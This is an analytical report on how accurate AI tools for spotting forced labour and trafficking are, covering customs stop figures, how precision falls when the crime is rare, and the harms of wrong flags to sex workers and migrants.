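Altana sells a map of global trade that customers can search for hidden suppliers. Sayari combines company registers with trade records to trace owners and business partners. Kharon researches companies linked to sanctions or forced labour and sells the results as screening data. Assent, a Canadian company, mainly collects declarations and documents from manufacturers' suppliers, so its results depend partly on what those suppliers choose to disclose.

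None of the four appears to have published the precision or recall of its forced-labour alerts. Vendors often advertise how many companies or shipments their data covers, but wide coverage does not imply accuracy, and a larger graph also contains more companies with similar names. A vendor could estimate how many of its matches and links are wrong at fairly low cost by checking each name and link in a random sample of alerts against original documents.

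CBP signed a two-year contract with Altana in October 2025. Axios' *CBP taps Altana's AI for trade enforcement*, which relies on the company's account, reports that officers will use the platform to look for forced labour and drug smuggling and to speed up customs clearance. A first-phase pilot will screen "hundreds of millions of transaction line items" from current and past records. CBP will also evaluate AI agents that predict problems such as a wrong tariff code or a false country of origin. Much of the work therefore concerns tariffs rather than forced labour. CBP had already bought access to Altana's Atlas product in 2023 to find and block goods linked to forced labour.

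The contract also covers a way for importers to have their supply chains verified before the goods arrive. This could prevent some false alerts, because Lotus's customer could show CBP, before any container was stopped, which Jinhe made the yarn. *Navigating the Complexities of Forced Labor Laws* (Santos, Rock and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that CBP has begun working with technology companies on such checks, but that the checks are at an early stage and only certain ports accept them.

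### Shipments stopped since 2022

CBP publishes a dashboard of the shipments it stops under the Uyghur Act. It changed its counting method in January 2026, so two correct figures for the same year can differ by a factor of three. The table uses the old method. US fiscal years run from October to September.

| Fiscal year | Shipments stopped | Value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (from June 21) | 1,491 | $465 million | $312,000 |
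| 2023 | about 4,000 | about $1.3 billion | about $330,000 |
| 2024 | about 4,600 | about $1.8 billion | about $390,000 |
| 2025 | 7,423 | $191 million | $26,000 |

The 2022 figures are from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *UFLPA Enforcement Data Provided by CBP*. The 2023 and 2024 counts are based on monthly averages that DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025) and other members of Congress took from the dashboard for a letter to CBP. Santos and colleagues give the 2025 count and the 2024 and 2025 values. The 2023 value is the $3.81 billion total in Miller's *CBP Updates UFLPA Statistics Dashboard* (2026) minus the values for the other periods.

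Troutman Pepper Locke gives a slightly lower count of about 7,325 shipments for 2025. Either way, the number of stops rose by about 60% in a year while their total value fell by almost 90%, so the average stopped shipment was worth about a fifteenth as much as the year before. CBP stopped many cheap items, including 5,909 consignments of drones (by the new method) worth about $1,500 each. Another 442 consignments of semiconductor devices and similar goods, many of them for solar power, averaged about $267,000 each and made up over 60% of the total value.

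CBP stopped far fewer shipments later in the year. It stopped 4,255 between December 2024 and February 2025, more than half of the year's total, as importers rushed to bring in goods before new tariffs, according to The American Prospect (2025). From April to August 2025, CBP stopped an average of 224 a month.

DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi suspect that CBP moved staff from forced labour to tariffs. Michael Littenberg, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, suggests in The Wire China's *Has Trump Shelved the Uyghur Forced Labor Law?* that companies may be importing fewer prohibited goods. Less screening and fewer violations would both reduce the number of stops, so that number alone cannot show which explanation is right. The value of stopped goods has remained low since then. Holland & Knight (2026) report a total of $294.76 million for fiscal 2025 and the following seven months, which leaves about $103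 million for those seven months.

CBP counted 22,398 stopped shipments in fiscal 2025 under its new method, which counts each type of product separately, so a consignment of shirts, dresses and trousers counts as three shipments. The total also includes shipments that CBP's systems halted briefly without the importer ever hearing about it. The higher number therefore does not mean stricter enforcement.

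Some published figures cannot be reconciled. Santos and colleagues list 11,816 stops for fiscal 2024 under the old method. But DHS (2024), CBP's parent department, counted just over 9,000 from June 2022 to July 2024, so the larger number must come from a different count. A CBP spokesperson told The Wire China that the old method gave an average of 954 stops a month in fiscal 2025 (about 11,400 for the year), which is also far above the monthly figures on the old dashboard. The dashboard once listed only 14 stops for July 2025, which CBP corrected to 184 after a reporter asked about it.

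### What happened to the stopped shipments

Decisions can take months, so the dashboard's early totals include many pending cases. No consistent breakdown is available for fiscal 2024. The table combines early totals from Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing* and Kharon's *CBP Releases Latest Figures on Forced Labor Enforcement* with the law firms' figures for fiscal 2025.

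| Period | Stopped | Denied entry | Released | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 to May 2023 | 4,269 | 679 (16%) | 1,608 (38%) | 1,985 (46%) |
| June 2022 to early December 2023 | over 6,000 | about 2,500 (40%) | about 2,700 (44%) | about 1,000 (16%) |
| Fiscal 2025 | 7,423 | 6,156 (83%) | about 480 (6.5%) | about 790 (11%) |

An importer can get goods released in two ways (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). It can show that the Act does not apply, for instance because the yarn came from a different Jinhe, which reveals a mistake about the supply chain. Or it can accept the link with Xinjiang or a listed company and prove that there was no forced labour, which means that the link was real but the presumption was wrong. The dashboard combines the two, so the 6.5% release rate for 2025 does not measure how often CBP flagged goods wrongly.

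CBP may also release goods that involved forced labour if the importer's documents are false or leave out a supplier. Members of Congress have asked why CBP clears goods it had stopped over a possible link to Xinjiang, and want it to report more about its reviews of such goods, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Forced Labor Enforcement Sought by Lawmakers*.

A denial doesn't prove that a flag was right either. In CBP's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) Data Dictionary* (2023), "denied" includes goods that the importer re-exported. An importer may prefer to send $1,500 worth of lawful drones elsewhere because tracing every component would cost more than the drones. Santos and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the high denial rate in 2025. They also report that, from April 2025, CBP refused some high-risk goods immediately instead of detaining them first,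 so importers lost an early chance to correct a mistake.

The new counting method makes the rates even harder to interpret. It lowers the denial rate for fiscal 2025 from 83% to 46% (10,225 denials among 22,398 stops), although CBP changed none of its decisions.

The figures also do not measure how well AI works, because the dashboard does not separate stops that began with an AI alert from those that began with a tip, an officer's search or a simple match with the Entity List. Fiscal 2025 ended before CBP signed its two-year contract with Altana, so the 2025 release rate cannot measure the new pilot's accuracy. Officers may have used the older Atlas product that year, but CBP has not published how many stops resulted from it or how many of those shipments it later released.

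## How many flags are wrong when the crime is rare

The customs figures do not show how many flags were wrong, but anyone who knows a system's recall and specificity can estimate the number for a given prevalence of forced labour. If forced labour is rare among the screened cases, even a system that does very well in tests can produce more wrong flags than right ones.

### The precision formula

Multiplying the number of screened cases by the prevalence gives the number of positives. The system flags a share of them equal to its recall:

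right flags = cases × prevalence × recall

The other cases are negative. The system wrongly flags a share of them equal to 1 − specificity, the false-positive rate:

wrong flags = cases × (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Dividing the right flags by all flags cancels out the number of cases and gives the precision:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ [recall × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

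One of the job-offer classifiers that Siraj and colleagues tested caught 28 of 33 deceptive advertisements (84.8% recall) and wrongly flagged 1 of 60 legitimate ones (a 1.7% false-positive rate). So 28 of its 29 flags were right, a precision of 97%, but more than a third of the test advertisements were deceptive. The table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to 100,000 advertisements.

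| Prevalence | Deceptive | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35.5% (as in the test) | 35,484 | 30,108 | 1,075 | 97% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 8,485 | 1,500 | 85% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 848 | 1,650 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 85 | 1,665 | 5% |

The number of wrong flags barely changes between the last three rows. Precision falls because there are fewer deceptive advertisements to find.

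The prevalences of 10%, 1% and 0.1% are assumptions, because there appears to be no reliable figure for the share of online job offers that lead to forced labour. The global rate of forced labour, 3.5 people per thousand (0.35%), lies between the last two, but it is a share of people, not job offers.

The classifier is about 51 times as likely to flag a deceptive advertisement as a legitimate one, so its likelihood ratio is about 51. If 1% of advertisements are deceptive, the odds that a given one is deceptive are 1 to 99 before a flag and 51 to 99 after it. The probability after a flag is therefore 34%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this reasoning to tools that predict whether a defendant will commit a violent crime before trial. For half of the flags to be right, the likelihood ratio has to be 19 at a prevalence of 5% and 99 at 1%. Pollanen estimates that the tools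 in American courts reach only 2 to 6.

Developers often report ROC AUC, but this measure does not depend on how common the crime is, so it does not show how many flags are wrong when the crime is rare. Pollanen estimates that a tool with an AUC of 0.70 has a precision (the share of flags that are correct) of about 70% when half of the cases are positive, and about 10% when 3% are.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) tested the formula on financial data, where official records show which events happened. The detector flagged sudden price moves as signs of economic announcements, such as new inflation figures. Its precision was 100% and 91% on two sets of dates where announcements were common, but 18.3% on a third set, where only about one date in ten had an announcement. For that third set, the formula predicted 17.7%, while the average of the first two results would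 have suggested 95.5%.

The formula assumes that recall and specificity are the same in use as in the test. This is safe only if the new cases resemble the test cases, as *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) points out. All the legitimate advertisements in the test came from vetted employers, so precision on a real job board is probably lower than in the table.

### What a small test leaves open

Another of the classifiers caught 29 of the 33 deceptive advertisements and flagged none of the 60 legitimate ones. If its true false-positive rate were 5%, it would still have a 4.6% chance (0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times) of getting through 60 legitimate advertisements without an error. Statisticians usually treat a rate as ruled out when that chance is below 5%, so the test only just rules out 5%. A handy approximation for a test without errors is

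highest plausible false-positive rate = 3 ÷ number of negatives tested

Among 100,000 advertisements with a prevalence of 1%, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 5% would produce 4,950 wrong flags and about 879 right ones, a precision of 15%. A test result with no wrong flags is therefore compatible with a precision anywhere from 15% to nearly 100%. For the classifier with one error in 60, the highest plausible false-positive rate by the same standard is 7.7%, and its precision at that rate would be 10%.

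Uncertainty about recall affects precision much less than uncertainty about the false-positive rate. With 29 of 33 cases caught, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 97%. At a prevalence of 1% and a false-positive rate of 5%, that range moves precision only from 13% to 16%. Developers with a limited budget would therefore learn more about precision by testing more legitimate advertisements. To show that at least half of its flags would be right at a prevalence of 1%, this classifier would have to classify about 340 legitimate advertisements without an error. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would need about 3,400.

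### When nobody knows the prevalence

Even careful surveys produce a range of prevalence estimates. For *The Prevalence and Characteristics of Labor Trafficking in Brazilian Agriculture*, Singer Babiarz, Brunner and colleagues surveyed farming households in four Brazilian states and estimated that between 1.75% and 5.4% of agricultural workers had been trafficked within five years, depending on the method and definition. If a tool screened these workers with the same recall and false-positive rate as the job-offer classifier in the first table, its precision would be 48% at the lower prevalence and 74% at the higher.

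The survey also found that nearly 95% of the workers had experienced at least one exploitative practice related to trafficking. If a tool flagged all of these workers, only about 2% to 6% of its flags would be correct, even if it missed no real cases.

Joo and colleagues built a model that flagged 28% of fishing vessel-years and caught 89% of the reported cases. If the reported vessels are typical of all offenders, its precision (recall × prevalence ÷ share flagged) would be 16% at a prevalence of 5%, and 64% at 20%.

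### Choosing the threshold

Two versions of the job-offer classifier show roughly how many more wrong flags a lower threshold can produce. They use different features, so the comparison only approximates a change of threshold. One version caught 28 of 33 deceptive advertisements with one wrong flag, and the other caught all 33 with four wrong flags. Among 100,000 advertisements, 1% of them deceptive, the second version would find about 152 more deceptive ones than the first and produce 4,950 more wrong flags, or about 33 for each extra deceptive advertisement found.

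Whether this is worth it depends on what happens after a flag. Acting does more good than harm on average if

probability that the flag is right > harm of a wrong flag ÷ (harm of a wrong flag + harm of a missed case)

Suppose a charity phones people who answered a suspicious job offer, and missing a real case is 50 times as bad as giving an unnecessary warning. The charity should then call whenever the probability of a real case is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. If a wrongful arrest is three times as bad as failing to arrest a trafficker, police should require a probability of at least 75% before making an arrest. These ratios are invented, and people will disagree about them, but few would use the same threshold for a phone call and an arrest.

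Ship inspections fall in between. A wrong flag takes up some of the crew's time and may keep the inspector from checking another ship. In practice, staffing may determine the threshold. A port that can inspect 20 vessels a month can take the 20 with the highest scores. The work is also spread across many ports. According to Joo and colleagues, the vessels their model flagged visited 681 ports in 108 countries in 2020.

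An arrest needs much stronger evidence than any of these systems provides. If 1% of cases are true, a system would have to be 297 times as likely to flag a true case as to flag a false one for 75% of its flags to be correct. In a favourable test, the job-offer classifier was about 51 times as likely. Police could raise the threshold, but they would miss more victims, so it makes more sense to treat the flag as a lead and look for independent evidence.

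Siraj and colleagues suggest a threshold of 0.75 for job platforms, which want to avoid removing honest offers, and 0.35 for labour inspectorates, which want to miss as few victims as possible. The difference is sensible, but the numbers are easy to misread when deceptive advertisements are rare. Suppose the scores were accurate probabilities for the test advertisements, 35% of which were deceptive. On a job board where 1% are deceptive, an advertisement with a score of exactly 0.75 would have only about a 5% chance of being deceptive. One with a score of 0.35 would have about a 1% chance, the same as an advertisement picked at random.

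Developers can rescale the scores to match the true prevalence, if they know it. This would make the probabilities more accurate but would not improve precision, as Pollanen shows. Rescaling keeps the cases in the same order, so the system flags the same cases as before for any number of flags.

### When investigators check only the flags

Once a system is in use, investigators usually check only what it flags. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which a model scores each case, someone learns the truth only if the score reaches the threshold, and the developers may then retrain the model on those cases alone. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, called "verification bias", according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). It arises when doctors select only some patients for the definitive test for a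 disease.

In the example with 1,000 deceptive advertisements among 100,000, investigators who checked every flag would find 848 of them and would not learn of the other 152. Since the system had flagged every case they knew about, its recall would appear to be 100%. If the developers then used unflagged advertisements as examples of legitimate ones, they would train the next model to overlook offers similar to the 152 missed cases.

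Past policing can shape the next model in the same way. Suppose two towns have the same number of trafficking victims, but police records list 11 cases in one and 9 in the other. If police always search the town with more recorded cases and find one new case a week, the records will show 21 and 9 after ten weeks. A model trained on them would rate the first town as more than twice as risky. Ensign et al. proved in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) that such a loop can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Adding crimes that residents report weakens the loop but does not remove it.

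Uneven policing can also lower precision for the people police watch most. Pollanen gives an example with two groups that have the same crime rate, 3%, and the same recall, 62.4%. Innocent people in the more heavily policed group have more entries in police records, so the false-positive rate there is 14.8%, compared with 1.1% in the other group, and precision is 11% rather than 64%. A trafficking model that counts past police contacts as signs of risk could have the same problem.

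Checking some low-scoring cases keeps a model from learning only from cases it already rates as suspicious. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) studied insurers that investigate only the most suspicious claims. In their simulations, a model updated with the results of those investigations could fail to learn which claims were fraudulent, however many claims the insurer investigated. The model did learn when investigators picked claims at random in proportion to their scores, so that a claim with a score of 0.6 was twice as likely to be picked as one with 0.3. Most of the effort still went into suspicious claims, but every claim had some chance of being investigated.

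*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) explains that the US tax authority uses a set of research audits to estimate how much tax people fail to pay and to train its risk model. The model then selects other returns for audit, but the authority does not use the results of those audits to make the estimate or train the model. From 2006 to 2011, it carried out roughly 13,000 to 15,000 research audits a year, which represented over 130 million returns.

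### A field test that would measure both errors

A similar approach could measure the precision and recall of a forced-labour system:

1. The developers fix the model and the threshold, then score every case from a set period, such as all job offers posted on a site in one month.
2. Researchers draw one random sample from the flagged cases and another from the unflagged ones.
3. Investigators who do not know the scores find out what happened in each case. For a job offer, they would interview people who took the job, away from the workplace, and apply the legal definition of forced labour.
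4. The researchers weight the results, so that if they checked one flagged case in five, each confirmed case among these counts as five.

Suppose the system flags 2,500 of 100,000 advertisements. Investigators check 500 of these and confirm 170, so precision is 34%, give or take about four percentage points. At that rate, about 850 of the 2,500 flags are correct. Investigators also check 2,000 of the 97,500 unflagged advertisements and find three deceptive offers, which suggests about 146 missed cases in total. The estimated recall is 850 ÷ (850 + 146), or 85%.

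The recall estimate is uncertain because it depends on just three cases. The true number of missed cases could plausibly be between 30 and 430, which would put recall between 66% and 97%. Researchers could narrow this range by checking more of the advertisements just below the threshold, where missed cases are most likely, and adjusting the sampling weights to match. If they can't carry out thousands of investigations, checking a few hundred randomly chosen flags would at least let them estimate precision.

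Investigators will not be able to resolve every case, so the researchers should calculate the results twice, once counting the unresolved cases as forced labour and once as negative. The checks also have to be safe for the people involved. For sex advertisements, this would mean voluntary interviews with outreach workers instead of random police visits.

No forced-labour system appears to have gone through such a test. The closest is a trial in Brazil of Bússola I.A., a tool that ranks tips about labour trafficking for prosecutors. A language model extracts details from each tip, such as whether it mentions violence or children, and a second model estimates how likely an investigation is to find trafficking. *Decision Support for Human Trafficking Case Prioritization in Brazil* (Babiarz, 2024) is the registered plan for the trial, which was to randomly assign 11 jurisdictions to use the tool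 and 12 to work without it, and to cover about 460 task forces, the teams that prosecutors send to inspect sites.

The trial's main outcome is the number of people rescued per task force. It also measures precision, the share of task forces that find trafficking. Past task forces rescued 6.9 people on average, and the researchers designed the trial to detect an increase to 11.9. The trial could easily miss a smaller increase that would still be valuable.

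According to the Human Trafficking Data Lab's *Better Targeted Anti-Trafficking Inspection Efforts in Brazil*, the tool launched in October 2023, a year before the trial was due to start, and has been widely adopted since. If prosecutors in the comparison group had already used it, the trial would probably understate its benefit.

No results appear to be available yet. *AI-Integrated Tools for Improved Civil Prosecution Outcomes in Trafficking Cases* (Babiarz, Miller and Seiler, 2026) describes a second trial, registered in June 2026, that will follow prosecutions and penalties until the end of 2027. Both trials can show whether the tool helps prosecutors choose among the tips they receive, but not how many trafficked workers the authorities miss, because every case starts with a tip.

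## What wrong flags do to sex workers and migrants

A wrong flag on a person can lead to an arrest, a closed bank account or a missed journey, while one on a fishing vessel may take up an afternoon of the crew's time with an inspector. Officers who find no trafficking may still find another offence, because selling sex is a crime in most of North America. In England and Wales it is legal, but keeping a brothel is not, so women who share a flat for safety may fear a police visit even if nobody controls them. Migrants without papers may also face removal from the country.

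### Police visits and stings

L'Hoiry, Moretti and Antonopoulos, in *Identifying Sex Trafficking in Adult Services Websites*, describe a checklist they developed with a police force in northern England. They reviewed earlier research and asked 26 experts, including police officers, charity staff and academics, what makes an advertisement suspicious. Officers tried out the checklist, called the Sexual Trafficking Identification Matrix (STIM), for two months in 2020. The search tool Traffic Jam picked out profiles, and officers then ticked the signs they saw on each one. More ticks put a profile in a higher risk category.

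In one case, the checklist rated a profile as high-risk, but officers recognised the advertiser as an independent sex worker. One case is not enough to estimate the error rate, but officers caught this mistake because they knew the advertiser. A woman new to the area, whom no officer knew, would not have had this protection.

A police visit can also go wrong when the flag is correct. The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Behind the Profile* (2026) draws on interviews with 12 British survivors of sexual exploitation. One recalled officers asking the women in a flat whether they wanted to be there, and leaving when they all said yes. Another said her exploiter sat next to her while the police were there. A third ran out of the back door when the police knocked.

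In the United States, investigators often choose advertisements by eye. The National Institute of Justice says stings aimed at people who look young are often unproductive, but does not say how many people are arrested in them. It also says police sometimes arrest a woman for prostitution and realise only later that she had a trafficker. Starting with an arrest can therefore harm both independent sex workers and trafficking victims.

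### Why migrants get more flags

In an invented example, a Romanian woman works independently in a British city where police have previously found Romanian victims. She travels between cities, charges less than local women and sees clients only at her hotel. Her advertisement is in poor English and uses text copied from someone else's. These details and her nationality match at least six of the 28 items on the first version of the STIM checklist. A British woman who does the same work from her own flat might match one.

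Most of the six ticks come from one fact, that she is a migrant who travels for work, so adding them up as separate evidence counts that fact several times. L'Hoiry and colleagues acknowledge that many items could apply to independent migrants, and warn against subjecting them to unwarranted police attention. The officers in the trial did not find nationality or body weight particularly useful.

In January 2026, the commissioner's researchers used a computer to apply a later version of the checklist to 62,900 advertisements from 12 websites. They could automate only 16 of its 35 indicators. About 59% of the advertisements had three or more of these, and 8% had none. When the researchers weighted the indicators by seriousness, the share scoring at least three rose to 66.5%. Each indicator still counted for at least one point, so weighting could not lower any score, but the researchers took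 the increase as a sign that serious indicators are common.

According to the analysis, an indicator is not evidence of trafficking. The commissioner still treats the figures as support for the survivors' accounts in the conclusion. Automation also removes the officer who might notice a mistake.

National Ugly Mugs' *Adult Services Websites (ASWs)* (2026), a briefing by a British safety charity for sex workers, offers innocent explanations for several of these signs. Some sites have separate sections for different parts of a city, so one woman may post the same phone number many times. Disabled sex workers may ask someone else to post advertisements and answer calls for them. Women who speak little English may copy a text because they can't easily write their own. The briefing also quotes the National Crime Agency's warning that red flags can produce false positives and miss victims.

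Siraj and colleagues built a job-offer classifier in which visa terms were among the strongest warning signs, so a platform that removed every flagged offer could deprive migrants of honest jobs. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on job boards, and it marked about 60% of massage jobs as risky. If police used such flags to choose which massage parlours to visit, many lawful workers could face document checks.

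No one appears to have published figures on how many migrants have faced an immigration check or removal because of a flag. To produce them, police would have to record what prompted each visit and what happened to everyone they found there, including people who were not victims.

### Closed accounts

Websites and banks can act on a suspicion without investigating it. According to National Ugly Mugs, advertising sites often close sex workers' accounts over misplaced concerns about trafficking, and many users get no clear explanation or right of appeal. Without an explanation, an advertiser cannot tell whether software or a moderator closed the account. Some larger sites screen payment details, identity documents and advertisements for signs of risk, and pass the most suspicious cases to the police.

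The charity has also seen banks close members' accounts because of payments to advertising sites, though the briefing does not say how many. It says Britain's financial regulator has acknowledged the risk that banks will act overzealously against sex workers.

*Sex Trafficking*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), explains that American banks must by law report transactions that suggest crimes such as sex trafficking. *Erased* (Blunt and Wolf, 2020) summarises a survey led by sex workers, in which a third of the 98 people who answered online had lost an account with a payment company. One of them lost $500 when PayPal closed her account in about 2015. The survey does not show how many closures began with a trafficking flag, because payment companies may have been enforcing their own rules against sex work.

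### The American laws of 2018

Two US laws known together as FOSTA-SESTA made websites liable if they knowingly assist, facilitate or support sex trafficking. Website operators who cannot tell trafficking from independent sex work can protect themselves by removing both. Craigslist closed its US personal ads section two days after the Senate passed the legislation. The Justice Department seized Backpage in April 2018, five days before the laws took effect. The US Government Accountability Office concludes that nobody can separate the effects of the seizure from those of the laws.

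Blunt and Wolf asked sex workers what had changed since that month. These are the answers from the 98 online respondents:

| Reported situation | Share |
|---|---|
| Difficulty advertising | 81% |
| Changed financial situation | 74% |
| Greater economic instability | 73% |
| Different access to sex workers' online communities | 70% |
| Unable to afford advertising | 46% |

Most also reported feeling less safe. They had lost some of the sites they used to check whether a client had been violent or had refused to pay. The researchers also surveyed 38 street-based sex workers, who did not report the same immediate effects.

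The survey is good evidence that many online workers lost income and safety tools, but it had no comparison group, and people harmed by the changes may have been more likely to answer. Blunt and Wolf also conclude that the changes increased violence against sex workers, but crime statistics do not clearly support this. Goldman's *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* summarises a study that found no statistically significant change in rapes or killings of women. The study also estimated a 2.5% fall in trafficking cases and a 5.7% rise in prostitution arrests, neither statistically significant. Many violent crimes against sex workers never reach the police, so the statistics cannot rule out an increase in violence.

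The best evidence that the laws reduced trafficking comes from a draft paper by Zeng, Chen and colleagues, *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?* They collected prices from two sites where clients review sex workers. Prices for the youngest people on these sites rose by 7% to 17% relative to prices for everyone else, which would make sense if fewer minors were for sale.

However, the sites do not list anyone as under 18 and reviewers guess the ages, so the researchers had to infer who might be a minor. Prices for adults aged 18 or 19 could also have risen if they had more trouble advertising than older women with regular clients. Zeng and colleagues have found a reason to investigate further, but have not shown that fewer children were trafficked.

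The evidence on police work is more consistent. According to GAO, the FBI reported in a 2019 document that its ability to find victims and traffickers fell significantly after Backpage closed. Investigators knew the site well, and it generally answered legal requests for information. Many of its successors moved abroad, where a request for evidence can take months or years. Officials gave a similar account to researchers funded by the National Institute of Justice, and participants in discussion groups blamed a fall in prosecutions on websites' lack of cooperation. This can be only part of the explanation, because federal trafficking cases had been declining since 2015.

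In a December 2024 letter, Senator Warren asked the US health and justice departments to study the laws' effects. She described the existing research as limited, but said early findings suggested that the laws and the closure of Backpage had undermined sex workers' safety and health (Warren, 2024).

### Alerts in airports

In *Improving Reliability of Human Trafficking Alerts in Airports*, Quarcoo and Radenkovic (December 2025) take a different approach, in which people in danger raise the alert themselves. They tested how nearby devices could pass a call for help to a security guard by Bluetooth, without mobile coverage or Wi-Fi.

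The test was a computer simulation with 200 travellers, 40 staff, 15 guards, and fixed devices at gates, shops and toilets. The researchers had no data on how people move through airports, so they used a street map of central Helsinki that came with the software. Over four simulated hours, two devices sent calls for help, with a new message every 25 to 35 seconds.

They compared two ways of passing messages between devices. In "epidemic" routing, each device gives a copy to every device it meets. "Spray and focus" limits the number of copies and passes them towards devices that have recently been near a guard.

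| Method | Guards' movements | Messages delivered | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Random | 52% | 92 minutes |
| Epidemic | Near the gates | 75% | 60 minutes |
| Spray and focus | Random | 99% | under 0.2 seconds |
| Spray and focus | Near the gates | 99% | under 0.2 seconds |

(Elsewhere, the paper gives the 75% figure for random patrols.)

The delay for spray and focus is suspiciously short. Nobody can take a step in a fifth of a second, so most messages must have travelled through devices already within range of each other. Epidemic routing could have used the same devices. Too many copies may have overloaded them, but the paper does not establish that this caused delays of an hour or more.

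The simulation also assumes that victims have a phone, know they are in danger and trust the guards. Many people who accept a deceptive job offer still believe the job is real when they reach the airport, so they would have no reason to call for help. The system would avoid wrong flags based on nationality or appearance, but the simulation does not include false alarms.

Quarcoo and Radenkovic also describe a programme that does stop travellers. Staff of the charity Love Justice International interview people along likely trafficking routes and use machine-learning models to assess their risk. They guide high-risk travellers to safety or refer them to the police. The programme has led to more than 30,000 interceptions and 1,100 arrests, or about one arrest for every 27 interceptions.

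This ratio does not measure the programme's precision, since one trafficker may have several victims and the recruiter may be far away. But an interception does not prove that the traveller was being trafficked. A traveller whom staff wrongly persuade to turn back could lose a legitimate job and the money spent on the journey. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to check the job offers of a random sample of intercepted travellers.

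### What the affected groups want

Many of the survivors in the commissioner's study wanted to ban sex advertising sites. They said the sites let traffickers run women's profiles while buyers stayed anonymous. Others wanted identity checks for both advertisers and buyers, and closer monitoring of every advertisement. One suggested that banks or other trusted companies should check identities, so women would not have to give their documents to the sites.

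The Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner recommends a public consultation on a ban and says that, until then, sites should have to report signs of exploitation to the authorities, including signs in payment and internet data. The recommendation sets no threshold for reporting. A rule requiring sites to report every advertisement with three or more of the automated indicators would have covered about 37,000 of the 62,900 advertisements in the sample.

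In *Hubris and hypocrisy* (2023), the campaign group Nordic Model Now also opposes the sites, calling them "pimping websites" and objecting to the idea that people have a right to advertise prostitution.

National Ugly Mugs argues that banning sex work advertising sites would push sex workers onto the street or into disguised massage advertisements, where both clients and victims would be harder to check. It wants clear rules, a right of appeal and ways to report a concern without automatically involving the police. Decrim Now's *HASC Trafficking Inquiry Report*, a joint statement by groups that include migrants' rights and anti-trafficking organisations, also opposes criminalising the sites.

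British police bodies do not support a ban either. The National Crime Agency warns that closing sites "just risks displacing the problem", and national police guidance from 2019 says that police should not focus on independent sex workers. For its *Adult Services Websites Summary* (2023), the anti-slavery charity Unseen interviewed police, charities and five advertising sites. They favoured identity checks, compulsory data sharing and moderation that protects consenting sex workers.

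Tool makers emphasise speed and the number of victims found. L’Hoiry and colleagues report that Marinus Analytics credits Traffic Jam with identifying 3,800 victims in 2019, while Thorn credits Spotlight with helping to identify almost 15,000 trafficked children since 2016. Neither total includes the number of people wrongly flagged.

The survivors' accounts are strong evidence that an apparently independent profile can hide coercion. They don't show how common this is, because the researchers found all 12 women through organisations that support exploited people. Coerced women are probably underrepresented among those who contact National Ugly Mugs, because a woman whose trafficker controls her phone is less likely to do so.

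### Offering help before making arrests

Some charities contact advertisers directly instead of sending the police. Bhalerao, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *Ethics and Efficacy of Unsolicited Anti-Trafficking SMS Outreach*, studied a platform that collects phone numbers from sex advertisements so that charities can send mass text messages. They interviewed six of its developers, 17 people from outreach organisations, and 24 people who sold or had sold sex.

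The platform does not rate the risk of trafficking. Charities can choose recipients by details such as age, gender and place, but otherwise treat every advertiser as a potential victim. About 5% of recipients reply, including people who ask the charity to leave them alone. If 20 of 1,000 recipients were trafficking victims and they replied as often as everyone else, the charity would hear from one of them.

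Many charities wanted the people they contacted to leave sex work, while the sex workers more often wanted money, housing, counselling, or legal or medical help. Some sex workers welcomed the contact or would have welcomed it. Others objected to religious messages, texts outside their working hours and the loss of privacy. One charity worker admitted sometimes contacting people again after they said no. Charities also worried that a trafficker might read the messages, which could put a victim at risk.

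The charities reported more success when people approached them, for example through a hotline or a referral from another organisation. This does not prove that hotlines find more victims, because people who call have already decided to seek help. Bhalerao and colleagues still make a good case for offering practical help through organisations that sex workers already trust, since an unwanted offer of housing does less harm than an unnecessary arrest.

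Police are still needed when there is a trafficker to stop. Software can help investigators, as it did in the San Francisco prosecution that involved Memex search tools and in the raids on Brazilian charcoal camps.

One British survivor escaped and moved away before reporting her exploiter. Officers treated her as a victim from the start, and a court later convicted him. Another survivor worked with charities that joined police on trafficking operations so that women could talk to someone other than an officer. No study appears to have compared these joint visits with ordinary police visits. Researchers could randomly assign flagged addresses to either kind of visit, then count the victims who accepted help and the people who lost their home, income or right to stay.

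## Reuse of the data for other surveillance

Trafficking databases contain every advertisement that a scraper copies, whether or not software later flags it. Most of the records therefore describe people nobody has accused of a crime or identified as a victim. Police, immigration officers and private groups can use these records and the tools for searching them for purposes other than finding trafficking.

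### What the databases contain

Freeman and colleagues trained their language models on 240 million advertisements, which include 19.8 million different texts and 88 million image hashes. DIG, the Memex search system that more than 200 law enforcement agencies use, contains over 100 million advertisements, according to Hundman and colleagues. One person may post hundreds of advertisements, so these totals are not counts of people.

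| Stored item | What someone could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Text | Working name, services, prices and often ethnicity |
| Phone number | Legal name, if the person uses the same number elsewhere |
| Photograph | Face, tattoos or the inside of a home |
| Image hash | Whether a picture the searcher already has appeared in an advertisement |
| City and date | Where the person was working and when they moved |

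Suppose a woman sold sex for three months in 2021 and now teaches at a school. She may have deleted her advertisements, but anyone with her old phone number and access to a database could still find them.

Police officers can search the Memex system and commercial tools such as Traffic Jam. Freeman's database is proprietary, but his team has released a sample of over 10 million advertisements posted on nine sites between May and August 2022. They disguised the numbers in the texts, removed the names of the sites and replaced pictures with hashes.

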